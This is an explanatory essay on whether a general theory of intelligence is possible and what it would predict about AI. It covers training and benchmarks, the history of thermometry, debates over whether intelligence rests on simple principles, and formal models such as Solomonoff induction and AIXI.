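# Whether a general theory of intelligence is achievable, and what it would let us predict about AI

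## What a general theory of intelligence would be, and what it would predict

A general theory of intelligence would be a small set of principles that explains and predicts intelligent performance in any animal, human or machine. General intelligence is a system's ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including tasks that neither its design nor its training prepared it for. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many accounts of general intelligence, but none is generally accepted. AI developers have built systems without an accepted account, largely by trial and error.

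Before a company starts an expensive training run, it would like to know what the finished system will be able to do and which test would show it. Developers can currently forecast some of the numbers that training produces, but predicting which skills will come with those numbers is much harder because of how they build the systems.

### How developers train and test a neural network

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

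Greene (2026) describes the procedure in *Compression and Intelligence*. Developers start with random weights, so the first predictions are useless. They run a passage through the network, compare its probabilities with the tokens that come next in the passage, and compute the loss, which is high when the network gave those tokens low probability. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how a small change to each weight would change the loss, and the training software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Repeating these steps over an enormous body of text is called pretraining.

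The loss has an exact definition. If the network gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the surprisal of that token is −log₂ p bits: one bit if p was 1/2, two bits if it was 1/4, almost none if the network was nearly certain. For a text of T tokens the loss is the average surprisal:

loss = −(1/T) × [log₂ p(x₁) + log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log₂ p(x_T | x₁ … x_T₋₁)]

Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, so it measures the same thing on another scale. A perplexity of 8 means that the network's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

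Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make well-rated behaviour more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

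Nobody writes the skills in by hand, so developers have to find out afterwards which ones the system has. They usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They use it to estimate capability, meaning what the system can do when it is well prompted and equipped, rather than what it usually does. But a benchmark can only include a sample of tasks, and the interesting question is how well the system does on cases that were absent from its training, which is called generalisation.

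The website If Anyone Builds It accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two critics of the race to build superhuman AI. Its page *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* gives the example of two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her usual trips, but she is in trouble as soon as she has to go somewhere new.

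A network could learn to add two-digit numbers by storing the answers to all 8,100 possible sums, or by acquiring the rule for adding and carrying. Either network would score 100% on a benchmark of two-digit sums, but only the one with the rule could also add three-digit numbers. *What is intelligence?* (Vastola, 2025) argues that limited memory pushes real systems towards rules, because the world contains too many situations to list. This is a reason to expect some generalisation from a large network, but we can't infer from it which rules the network has found.

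Moving from two-digit to three-digit sums is a small example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations where developers trained or tested a system and the situations where people use it.

### Four things that can pass for a theory

People easily mistake a definition, a measurement or a reliable trend for a theory. Temperature illustrates the differences because scientists now have all four and acquired them at different times.

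People first defined temperature roughly, by how warm things felt, and the thermometer later let them measure it. The gas law that volume grows in proportion to absolute temperature at fixed pressure is an empirical regularity. Statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of heat from the motion of molecules, is an explanatory theory. It identifies the temperature of a simple gas with the average kinetic energy of its molecules (the average is 3/2 kT, where k is a constant and T the absolute temperature). Physicists can derive from the theory both the gas law and its failure in dense gases, where the molecules attract one another and take up an appreciable share of the space.

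Even measuring temperature was hard. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) recounts the history, drawing on the work of the philosopher Hasok Chang. In 1776 the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water, and the Royal Society appointed a committee to resolve the problem. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, and the water then didn't boil until it reached 112.2°C. Choosing a thermometer fluid also involved a circular problem. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water can give different readings in between, and finding out which fluid expands evenly requires a thermometer that is already trustworthy.

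The French experimenter Victor Regnault made progress by testing only whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another when he varied their construction. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled with air of different densities agreed to within about 0.3°C. This did not prove that air thermometers gave the true temperature, but it gave physicists a consistent instrument to use while they still lacked a theory of temperature.

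*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) applies the comparison to AI, citing temperature as a construct that people had to invent before they could measure it.

Intelligence already has definitions, probably too many. Vastola defines it as the ability to accomplish complex goals under constraints, such as limited time, energy and memory. He also reports an argument by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that a field can progress without definitions, as the Wright brothers did: they never needed a precise definition of flying, and anyone could see their aeroplanes improve. Vastola accepts this but still thinks a working definition helps, because it separates questions that researchers can act on from purely philosophical ones.

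AI research also has measures, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It has regularities too, such as the steady rise of the best score on that index. But in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research institute Epoch AI, which produces the index, found that the rise became almost twice as fast from about April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. Extrapolating from the earlier scores could not have predicted when the rate would change. An explanatory theory should explain what the rate depends on, as molecular motion explains both the gas law and its exceptions.

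A field can improve its measures for a long time without producing such a theory. In *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, a paper forthcoming in the *European Journal for Philosophy of Science*, the philosopher Gökhan Akbay contrasts thermometry with intelligence testing. Better thermometers led to a better understanding of heat, which led to better thermometers. On Akbay's account, designers of IQ tests checked their tests against teachers' judgements and other test scores, a circular process that made the tests more reliable and less biased but explained little about intelligence itself. Akbay also reports that the field kept going because the tests were useful for prediction. AI benchmarks could likewise be useful for decades without a theory behind them.

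### What the theory would be about

Researchers who want a theory of intelligence want theories of different things. Some want a theory of the ideal agent, which would describe the best possible behaviour for a given goal, whatever the agent is made of. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence measure is part of this work. It scores an agent by its average success across all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. A theory of the ideal agent sets a standard, but may leave open how close any real machine comes to it.

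Other researchers study how data, network size and training method determine what a network can do after training. Scaling laws describe regularities in this learning process. They are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data or computing power. Still others try to explain which mechanisms inside a trained system produce its answers.

The process that produces an intelligent system can be far simpler than the system itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from a "much simpler and less interpretable process", the training of a predictor on a very large body of data. From afar, he notes, modern AI may still look like older software, a collection of techniques for particular abilities. The training recipe fits into a few paragraphs,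 but it produces billions of numbers whose joint workings nobody fully understands. Similarly, natural selection can be stated in a few sentences, but it produced organs as complex as the kidney, which takes textbooks to describe.

A simple recipe for building a system is weak evidence that the finished system works in a simple way. A network that is very hard to understand might also have come from a process that follows simple laws. Much of the disagreement about whether a theory is possible arises because some writers mean a theory of the process and others mean a theory of the finished system.

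In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang asks for a theory that covers both natural and artificial minds. It should be descriptive, summarising and explaining what people observe of intelligence in nature, and prescriptive, giving principles for building intelligent systems. Aerodynamics does both for flight, since the same equations apply to a gull's wing and an airliner's.

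Wang says that no existing theory of intelligence meets both requirements. He argues that psychologists mostly equate intelligence with human intelligence and seldom try to separate out the part that does not depend on being human. Computer scientists, in his view, equate it with solving problems and rarely distinguish intelligent ways of solving them from unintelligent ones. He offers his own theory, along with a design for a reasoning system, NARS, so he is not a neutral judge of competing theories. His two requirements are still useful, because they would rule out both a theory that fits only brains and a formula that fits only today's language models.

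Wang and Vastola disagree about what counts as intelligent. Wang wants a fairly sharp criterion that excludes conventional computer programs, while Vastola treats intelligence as a matter of degree and accepts that bacteria have a little of it.

### What it would have to predict

A general theory of intelligence would be useful for AI because it would predict which training conditions produce general ability, which tests detect it, and whether the results of those tests hold in new circumstances.

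According to Kaplan, developers can already use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. This forecast doesn't cover capability gained in later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly equal. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

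When Pachocki published OpenAI's record of loss across successive models in November 2026, Yudkowsky replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the remark in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, and notes that the graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. Anyone who had watched only the loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. This is a weakness of one measure, and a better one that also covered reinforcement learning might predict capabilities without any deep theory.

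A prediction about tests would specify which tasks a system must face, and under what circumstances, for the result to show whether it is generally intelligent. Psychologists have worked on the same problem for a century. They use the word "construct" for the attribute a test is meant to measure, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) relays two classic ways a test can fail to measure it. The test may leave out part of the construct, or the scores may depend on something else. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives an AI example of the first failure: a benchmark meant to measure how well AI agents use tools may count only whether their calls to other software succeed, because a computer can score that automatically. An example of the second is a model that has seen the answers during training.

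Without some idea of what intelligence is, it is hard to tell whether a test of it leaves something out. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), a report on a Santa Fe Institute workshop, argues that this lack of understanding makes good metrics for AI harder to develop. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes a rule of thumb, which is to ask how much a system learns rather than how much it knows, but admits that no mature formal theory of generality supports it. The rule would favour tests with unfamiliar material, but it does not specify how unfamiliar the material should be or how many kinds would be enough.

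Whether results carry over to new conditions is the problem of distribution shift, and thermometry had a version of it. Mercury freezes at about −40°C. Granados Mateo recounts that to find that point with a mercury thermometer, Henry Cavendish had to assume that mercury kept contracting regularly until it froze, which nobody had shown. Claude Pouillet later compared an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which works by electricity, and they gave roughly the same figure. Scientists can therefore extend a measure to new conditions without a finished theory if they have several instruments that work in different ways. Ten benchmarks of exam questions are a poor substitute for such instruments, because a model could do well on all ten for the same irrelevant reason.

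Researchers give four main answers to whether a general theory could supply these predictions:

- Some hold that intelligence rests on simple principles which people can discover, and that without them nobody can say which tests would reveal general AI or whether test results will last.
- Others think intelligence too varied for one compact theory, a view with some support from the Santa Fe workshop, whose speakers broadly agreed that it takes multiple forms and that different fields need different definitions.
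- A more practical camp expects measurement and trends to predict well enough, much as the physicist David Wolpert, at the same workshop, cited engineers' willingness to give up full understanding for accurate prediction.
- The remaining group would change the target, and work towards a learning mechanics, a mathematical theory of how training shapes neural networks, modelled on mechanics in physics.

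## The case that intelligence rests on simple principles and cannot be predicted without them

Researchers who expect a compact theory of intelligence make two claims that need separate evidence. They claim that intelligence rests on simple principles, and that without knowing those principles nobody can reliably predict what AI will do. A theory that let cities evacuate before an earthquake would be very useful, but that is no reason to think one exists.

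### Evidence that the principles exist

In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) looked for evidence on whether intelligence rests on simple principles. They were working at or visiting the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper begins with John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave AI its name, who said that matching human intelligence would take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects". The engineering project would start only after the theorists had made their discoveries. On this view, someone could write down the core of intelligence about as compactly as special relativity, and the rest would be engineering.

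Others, including Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, think the human mind is more like a Swiss army knife, a collection of special-purpose tools that evolution added one after another. If so, there is little reason to expect one theory to cover them all, and AI would advance by slowly accumulating techniques for more kinds of task.

Salamon and colleagues say that the two camps disagree about the intelligibility of intelligence, meaning how far efficient methods for general intelligence follow from simple principles rather than from many special-case solutions. The word "efficient" matters because, given infinite computing power and enough data, a program that fits easily into 100 lines of Python could predict any source of data at least as well as any other computable predictor. (AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, builds on the same idea.) So simple principles exist for a machine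 that nobody can build, and the open question is whether anything similarly simple works on real hardware.

Ordinary computers offer mild support for the view that intelligence rests on simple principles. The same chip can run a payroll, a weather forecast or a game of chess. The theory of computation explains why one machine can run any program, but doesn't guarantee that it will do so with a tolerable amount of time and memory. Salamon and colleagues therefore treat the usefulness of general-purpose hardware as an empirical discovery. They count it in favour of intelligibility because hardware is part of the problem of building AI.

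They also draw evidence from animals. If intelligence is intelligible, evolution could make an animal smarter just by adding more of the brain structures it already has, as an engineer can speed up a parallel computer by adding copies of a circuit. If intelligence is a collection of tricks, more tissue should help little. They compare this to the Manhattan phone book, where no simple edit to the first half will produce the numbers in the second half. Studies have found that brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across primate species, which supports the first view.

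More recent work weakens the brain-size evidence. Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, proposes that vertebrate intelligence comes in four levels (rodent, primate, human and cetacean) that differ in architecture as well as size. Larger brains need disproportionately more long-range wiring. In nine of ten mammal species, neurons follow the same rule for the density of ion channels, the pores that carry electrical signals. Human neurons have fewer channels than the rule predicts, which, according to Wack, frees energy for long-range connections. If that is right, evolution had to redesign the brain as well as enlarge it. But a theory that had to describe four architectures, rather than thousands of special-case tricks, could still be compact.

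Convergent evolution is perhaps better evidence. Complex learning evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses resembled a flatworm, so complex learning seems to have evolved several times from a very simple start. Salamon and colleagues add that nervous systems themselves may have been a fluke. Even if they evolve on almost no planets with life, we would still find ourselves on one where they did, because there would be no observers on the others.

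Salamon and colleagues found the evidence from human culture and the history of AI more ambiguous. The scientific method is a simple idea that made communities much better at solving problems, but so did potato farming and Arabic numerals, which have more specific uses. AI had progressed through both general methods for reasoning with probabilities and special tricks like PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. They concluded that the evidence "weakly" favoured intelligibility and called it extremely preliminary.

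### How their forecasts turned out

They also worked out what each view implied about the future of AI, so readers can check their forecasts against what happened over the next sixteen years.

| | If intelligence is highly intelligible | If it is not | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to human-level AI | A conceptual breakthrough | More hardware, or an accumulation of special-case tricks | A simple general method, with a vast amount of hardware and many small refinements |
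| Pace | Little warning | Gradual development | Years of visible and fairly continuous progress |
| Role of the brain | Brain-inspired AI comes before whole brain emulation (a working simulation of a particular brain) | Engineers copy the brain's tricks, because repeating evolution's search would cost too much | Loosely brain-inspired networks came first, and developers trained them by a costly search |
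| Beyond human level | AI has a large advantage over people in designing better AI, and its intelligence grows rather suddenly | Growth stays gradual | Still open |
| Transparency | People may understand AI well enough to show that it is safe | Black boxes, too complicated for proofs or advance control | Black boxes |

Both views were partly right about the route to current AI. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, the physicist Ganguli (2026) writes that vision, language and reasoning all came from scaling up large neural networks and fitting them to large amounts of data. That is much closer to one general method than to a separate tool for every task. But the method didn't come from a single moment of discovery. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher whom MIRI has supported, told Will Petillo in an interview that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) had existed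 in some form for decades before it took off around 2010. It needed better hardware and many details that people found mostly by trial and error. One of these is ReLU, a function inside the network that turns negative numbers into zero. It works better than the smooth curve it replaced, but no good theory explains why.

Salamon and colleagues listed "the gradual addition of hardware" as a sign of low intelligibility, which fits badly with their own argument about brains. If an animal getting smarter when evolution adds more of the same tissue suggests simple principles, then so does a network getting smarter when developers make it larger. It makes more sense to count scaling in favour of intelligibility.

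The forecast that AI would advance with little warning was mostly wrong. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose steadily both before and after its growth sped up in 2024, and Ganguli describes scaling laws as predictable enough to have motivated enormous investments. Only individual skills remained hard to predict.

Brain-inspired AI did come before whole brain emulation, but Salamon and colleagues had expected this to happen because researchers would "see why the brain works", and researchers still don't. In Webb and Miolane (2026), *The Geometry of Consciousness*, the mathematician Nina Miolane says that neuroscientists can now record as many as a million neurons in a living brain, but that the technology has outpaced the theory. The forecast for low intelligibility, that developers would avoid a resource-intensive search by copying the brain's tricks, was even less accurate.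 According to Ganguli, developers train a large language model on about ten trillion words, while a person is exposed to only about a hundred million. He says the training can draw tens of megawatts, compared with 20 watts for a brain.

The clearest failure concerns transparency. Salamon and colleagues expected simple principles and understandable systems to go together, but the simple principles turned out to be in the training procedure, which produces opaque systems. Ganguli says that scientists barely understand these systems' abilities or fragilities.

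It is hard to say how much this record counts against simple principles, because each forecast rested on the assumption that intelligence is intelligible. When such a forecast fails, either intelligence is less intelligible than supporters thought, or the prediction never followed from that assumption. For example, even if intelligence is intelligible, progress might be gradual just because data centres take years to build. The record is stronger evidence against the idea that simple principles bring sudden and transparent AI than against the idea that simple principles exist.

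### The argument from regularity

Yudkowsky and Soares argue more directly that there is something to discover about intelligence. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they ask how someone thousands of years ago could have guessed that people would one day understand fire. One clue was that fire kept happening in different places in much the same way, and there is usually a reason when something recurs like that. Last week's winning lottery numbers, by contrast, came up only once, and there is nothing behind them to understand.

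Yudkowsky and Soares think that human intelligence shows the same kind of repetition. The genes that built brains capable of chipping handaxes also built brains that could make spears and bows. More or less the same genes later built brains that could invent agriculture, guns and nuclear reactors, although evolution had never selected for the ability to design reactors. Bees, by contrast, have brains specialised for hives and can't build dams. Yudkowsky and Soares say that neuroscientists could fairly suspect there were no deep principles to find if people had needed a new brain area for every new kind of task. Since people didn't need one, the two infer that the genes had produced some pattern that worked over and over.

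This is a good argument against the view that the mind has a separate tool for each task. It is weaker as an argument for a compact theory, because a set of specialised abilities could also be versatile if people can combine them and put them to new uses. For example, Salamon and colleagues suggest that people might use their machinery for visual imagery to think about abstract ideas by analogy, which would help explain why we navigate easily but struggle with long sums in our heads. Culture also contributed, since the designers of the first reactors inherited Arabic numerals, the scientific method and centuries of physics. So the argument establishes that there is a pattern, but describing it might still take a thick textbook.

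Kosoy makes a similar argument from machine learning. Theorists have proved that when the data can be arbitrary, there are cases where no efficient procedure will find the right answer, even though a neural network could represent it. Yet networks do learn from text, audio and images, so the real world must have some property that makes it learnable. Because the same methods work on such different data, Kosoy expects this property to have a simple mathematical description. For example, the world might consist of parts that a learner can study more or less separately, at different scales of space and time. Salamon and colleagues draw a related conclusion from the no free lunch theorem, which implies that a method can do well on many tasks only if those tasks have something in common.

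This is probably the best reason to expect a theory, because it is based on an undisputed success across very different kinds of data. But Kosoy admits that nobody has the mathematical description yet.

Miolane gives more specific evidence. Researchers recorded 150 neurons in a part of the mouse brain that tracks the mouse's location. At any moment, the neurons' 150 firing rates define a point in a 150-dimensional space. As the mouse moves around, that point stays on the surface of a torus, a doughnut shape, although it could in principle be anywhere in the space. Miolane's lab and others then trained artificial networks to estimate their position from their velocity and their previous estimate. The activity of the artificial neurons also formed a torus, and did so again when the researchers started from different random weights. Researchers have also seen the torus in rats and, to some extent,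 in monkeys and humans.

Evolution and network training are very different processes, so the match suggests that both found a particularly good solution to the same problem. Miolane compares the discovery to Kepler's finding that planets move in ellipses, which Newton later derived from general laws. The lab wants to find the equations equivalent to Newton's laws, a goal Miolane calls a mathematical theory of intelligence. But the torus comes from one task, navigation. If brains and networks also share a good solution for recognising faces, and a different one for understanding grammar, the result could be a catalogue of special-case solutions rather than a general theory.

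Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people already understand some of the principles involved. Mathematicians can define exactly what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, and engineers understand every part of the chess computer Deep Blue because they wrote its code by hand. Deep Blue shows that a machine can be both superhuman and understandable, but it only plays chess, and a general theory has to explain systems that can do more than one thing.

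They also concede that a particular language model may have no short and complete description. It is so large that similar behavior may have many unrelated causes, with the relevant machinery scattered across many parts of the model. They reply that people understand fire even though nobody may ever be able to predict which ember will float off a burning log first.

The reply preserves the claim that a theory exists, but it may make the theory less useful. A company that wants to know whether its next model will write reliable software, or fail in odd circumstances, may be asking about embers. Another of their examples is more hopeful. A mechanic's model of a car's differential, the gears that let the wheels turn at different speeds, predicts precisely how the gears turn as long as they mesh properly. It doesn't predict what happens when the teeth wear down, and the mechanic knows this. A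 theory of intelligence with such clear limits would be useful even if it left a lot out.

### Why a trend would not be enough

Petillo asked Kosoy why researchers shouldn't just collect data on the AI systems that people use, look for patterns, and revise their theories when the patterns fail. Kosoy's answer has five steps:

1. Researchers measure existing systems and find a trend.
2. The trend only describes the range that they measured. Beyond it there may be a phase transition, where behaviour changes abruptly, and the earlier data may give no sign of it.
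3. Developers may also switch to different algorithms that behave in completely different ways.
4. Researchers can correct the trend afterwards, but if the AI is dangerous enough, the correction may come too late.
5. To extrapolate reliably, researchers therefore need a theory that explains the trend.

Boiling is a familiar phase transition. If you heat a pan of water and take its temperature every minute between 20°C and 80°C, you will see a steady rise. If you extrapolate from it, you will predict that the water will soon reach 120°C. You could not tell from your measurements that the temperature stops rising at about 100°C.

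AI developers have already run into a milder version of the third step. Pretraining loss became a much poorer guide to capability once they began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning. No disaster followed, and researchers could adjust their measures afterwards. Whether adjusting afterwards will always be enough depends on how much harm an unforeseen change could do before anyone responds.

The fifth step is too strong. A theory only helps if it is correct in the new range and covers the new algorithms, and a wrong theory could be worse than a trend because people would trust it more. All five steps are about why a theory would be useful, and they would be just as true if no such theory existed and forecasts stayed unreliable.

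Kosoy has a separate reason to think that theorists can make progress. Algorithms are mathematical objects, so theorists can study them without waiting for experiments, which physicists usually can't do with nature. But mathematics may not offer a shortcut. Salamon and colleagues take Blum's speedup theorem as a hint that, for some physical processes, the fastest way to predict the result is to run the process. If training a large network is like that, developers will only find out what the network can do by training it.

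Kosoy's theory is also not yet connected to today's AI. Kosoy is working on a mathematical theory of agents, meaning any systems that have goals, learn about their world and make long-term plans. Kosoy doesn't focus on deep learning, because nobody understands it mathematically yet, but hopes that other people will develop a theory of it that can be joined with the theory of agents. Failing that, the theory of agents might lead to new kinds of AI that people understand from the start, or suggest useful analogies. Until one of these things happens, a company can't use the theory to predict where the trend for its neural networks will break.

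In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis (2023) argues that general intelligence is all or nothing, and that an AI will become far more capable once it gains it. Ruthenis compares it to Turing completeness, the ability to run any program, which a machine either has or lacks. The comparison makes it plausible that some abilities have sharp thresholds, but does not show that general intelligence has one.

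A commenter replied that the threshold for Turing completeness is so low that some very simple systems meet it. If the threshold for intelligence is similar, AI may have crossed it long ago without anyone noticing a jump. The commenter also noted that planning, strategic games and language use had all once seemed to require a core of general intelligence, but engineers had achieved each without one.

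The commenter asked what the world would look like if there were no such threshold. Ruthenis answered that other animals would then often baffle people. We might watch an octopus do a series of things that clearly benefited it and be unable to work out why, whereas in reality we can usually understand what an animal is doing. This is a fair test but not a very demanding one, because people could understand minds simpler than their own even if intelligence came in degrees.

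Ruthenis also forecast that scaling up language models would not produce general intelligence, citing their lack of scientific breakthroughs. That evidence is out of date. The forecast is hard to score, partly because developers have done more than scale up the models, and partly because Ruthenis thinks outsiders would struggle to tell a weak general intelligence from a huge stock of learned skills.

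### Knowing the limit before training

The technology writer Kelly (2026), in *Without a theory of intelligence*, is more interested in saving money and effort. Kelly wants a theory that developers could use to judge whether an approach is close to the best possible before they spend $100 million on a training run. For example, they could use it to estimate whether today's language models are 1 percent or 90 percent of the way to what is physically possible with a GPU, the type of chip that runs them. If the answer is 1 percent, a company might do better to look for new methods than to buy more chips. Kelly compares AI development today to the decades when engineers built steam engines without a theory of heat.

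Such a theory might let us calculate how much energy and how many bits of data each unit of learning requires. Physicists have already worked out limits of this kind for much simpler things. Ganguli describes a recent result on the smallest error that a molecular sensor can achieve with a given amount of energy. Nobody has a similar result for intelligence, and it isn't obvious what the units would be. Even if someone found one, a company might learn from it how much room for improvement was left, but not which skills the improvement would bring.

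Kelly's stronger claim, that we can never predict what AI will do without a theory, is an exaggeration, since developers already forecast pretraining loss without one. Like Kosoy's five steps, Kelly's examples show why people would want a theory, but not whether one exists.

According to Kelly, a small group of scientists is trying to found a science of intelligence. Jacob Yates, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the group's conveners, sees early signs of a theory in two areas. One connects the physics of energy use in small, noisy systems with variational inference, a method for approximating probabilities that are too hard to calculate exactly. The other uses geometry to describe what a system can learn from data. The Yates Lab website introduces related ideas, including the free energy principle, which treats the brain as a system that keeps its surprise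 low.

Others have similar ambitions. Piantadosi's talk *One idea the science of intelligent systems needs* (2026) was part of a weekly Berkeley seminar based on the premise that a science of intelligence, with universal principles for brains and machines, will emerge this century. A Berlin research cluster called Science of Intelligence also wants to create a new discipline, according to its *Research Program*. But *Mathematics of Intelligences 2024* (2025), a white paper from IPAM, a mathematics institute at UCLA, describes the research communities involved as largely disconnected. These efforts suggest that serious people consider the search worthwhile, but they could be wrong about what they will find.

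Kelly admits that intelligence might turn out to be "squishy" and messy, like life, with no general theory to discover. Kelly's *Three modes of cognition* provisionally divides cognition into reasoning from knowledge, a sense of the physical world, and continuous memory and learning. These could be three results of the same principles or three separate subjects. Kelly says that if there is no general theory, it would be good to know sooner, but doesn't explain how anyone would find out. That could be difficult, because a long search without success could mean either that no theory exists or that the search needs more time.

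## Formal theories of ideal intelligence and what they predict

Mathematicians have a theory of intelligence for agents with unlimited computing power. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out how such an agent should make predictions. Around 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the method to decisions, and Shane Legg and Hutter later used it to define an intelligence score for every agent. The main formulas fit on one page and come with proofs, which is true of few other candidates for a general theory. It is less clear what we can learn from the theory about the AI systems people have built.

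### Predicting with every possible program

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) discuss a familiar kind of IQ question, which asks what number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, because each number is twice its position in the list. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four positions, then 58 for the fifth. Both rules fit the four given numbers equally well. People choose 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, a preference that philosophers call Occam's razor.

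Solomonoff's method needs an exact definition of "simpler". The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a trillion, since the program has to contain the whole record. The program must run on some computer, so the definition also has to specify a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

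Solomonoff's prior gives each hypothesis ν a starting weight of 2^−K(ν), so every extra bit of program halves the weight. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the resulting mixture as:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^−K(ν) × ν(x)

Here ν(x) is the probability that hypothesis ν assigns to the data x, and the sum covers every hypothesis that a program can express. Suppose a 10-bit program and a 20-bit program both fit the data so far. The 10-bit program has 2¹⁰ (1,024) times the weight of the 20-bit one, so it dominates the next prediction. If the next observation contradicts it, its weight drops to zero and the prediction then relies on the longer program.

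If some program can generate the whole sequence, this method is guaranteed to make at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's K wrong predictions, even if the sequence goes on forever. But Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that the guarantee doesn't specify when the errors will occur. Even an ideal predictor could pass a long test and make its mistakes afterwards.

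The choice of reference machine makes little difference to the guarantee. If a 500-bit program lets machine B imitate machine A, then any string that a 2,000-bit program can produce on A needs a program of at most about 2,500 bits on B. The 500-bit overhead does not grow with the length of the string. Mathematicians call this an invariance theorem.

The choice of prior still needs a justification. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) offers a proof that, given what a predictor can already draw on, it can beat Solomonoff's method only to the extent that extra information about the data is built into it. This is a good reason to treat the method as a standard, but it doesn't let us forecast how any real language model will perform, because the bound contains K, which nobody can compute for a large body of text. So far, Solomonoff's theory has not predicted the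 error rate of any actual system.

### Why general intelligence needs a regular world

A learner needs some preference among hypotheses. According to the no free lunch theorem, no learning method beats any other when we average over all possible problems. Suppose a learner has to label four objects 0 or 1, and has seen the correct labels for three of them. Two labellings fit those three, one with a 0 for the last object and one with a 1. If every labelling is equally likely, any guess will be right half the time, whatever the method. With ten possible labels instead of two, any guess would be wrong 90% of the time.

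People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that general intelligence is impossible. Lattimore and Hutter reply that its assumption of equally likely problems is strange. Under that assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would be no evidence that the sky will be blue tomorrow. If problems instead follow Solomonoff's prior, which favours structured ones, they prove that some method does better than chance. They describe this result as "extremely weak", since the advantage may be tiny.

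*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same case about practical machine learning. Real problems share much of their structure, and neural networks tend to favour the kinds of solution that such problems have. General intelligence is therefore compatible with the theorem, but it has to rely on regularities in the world, so a theory of intelligence would have to be partly a theory of those regularities. Saying that simple programs are more common is a start, but it is a very abstract description of a world that contains objects, animals and other people.

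A preference for simplicity also doesn't protect a learner from distribution shift. Lattimore and Hutter consider the sixteen strings of four bits, from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label of each string is its first bit. If a learner sees only the eight strings beginning with 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always answer 0", which is wrong on the other eight. If the trainer picks the examples by tossing a coin, the learner will very likely find the right rule. This is useful and proven advice about choosing training data, but practitioners were already picking their examples at random.

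### From prediction to action

An agent has to choose actions as well as make predictions, and its actions affect what it will see next. AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, handles this by adding planning to Solomonoff's method. At each moment AIXI does the following:

1. It weights every computable environment by 2^−K, multiplied by the probability that this environment gave to everything observed so far.
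2. For every possible plan, it calculates the total future reward to expect from this weighted mixture of environments.
3. It takes the first action of the best plan.
4. It observes the outcome and the reward, and starts again.

The second step lets AIXI accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Legg and Hutter illustrate the need for this with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward each round, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down earns sixteen times the resting reward. An agent must look at least two moves ahead to climb on purpose. AIXI looks as far ahead as rewards continue. It also explores without a special rule to do so, because learning more about the environment often raises its expected reward.

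No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI averaged over all computable environments with these weights, but another agent may well do better in a particular environment. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time. Each yes wins the note until the thirteenth, when the stranger shoots the player. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew.

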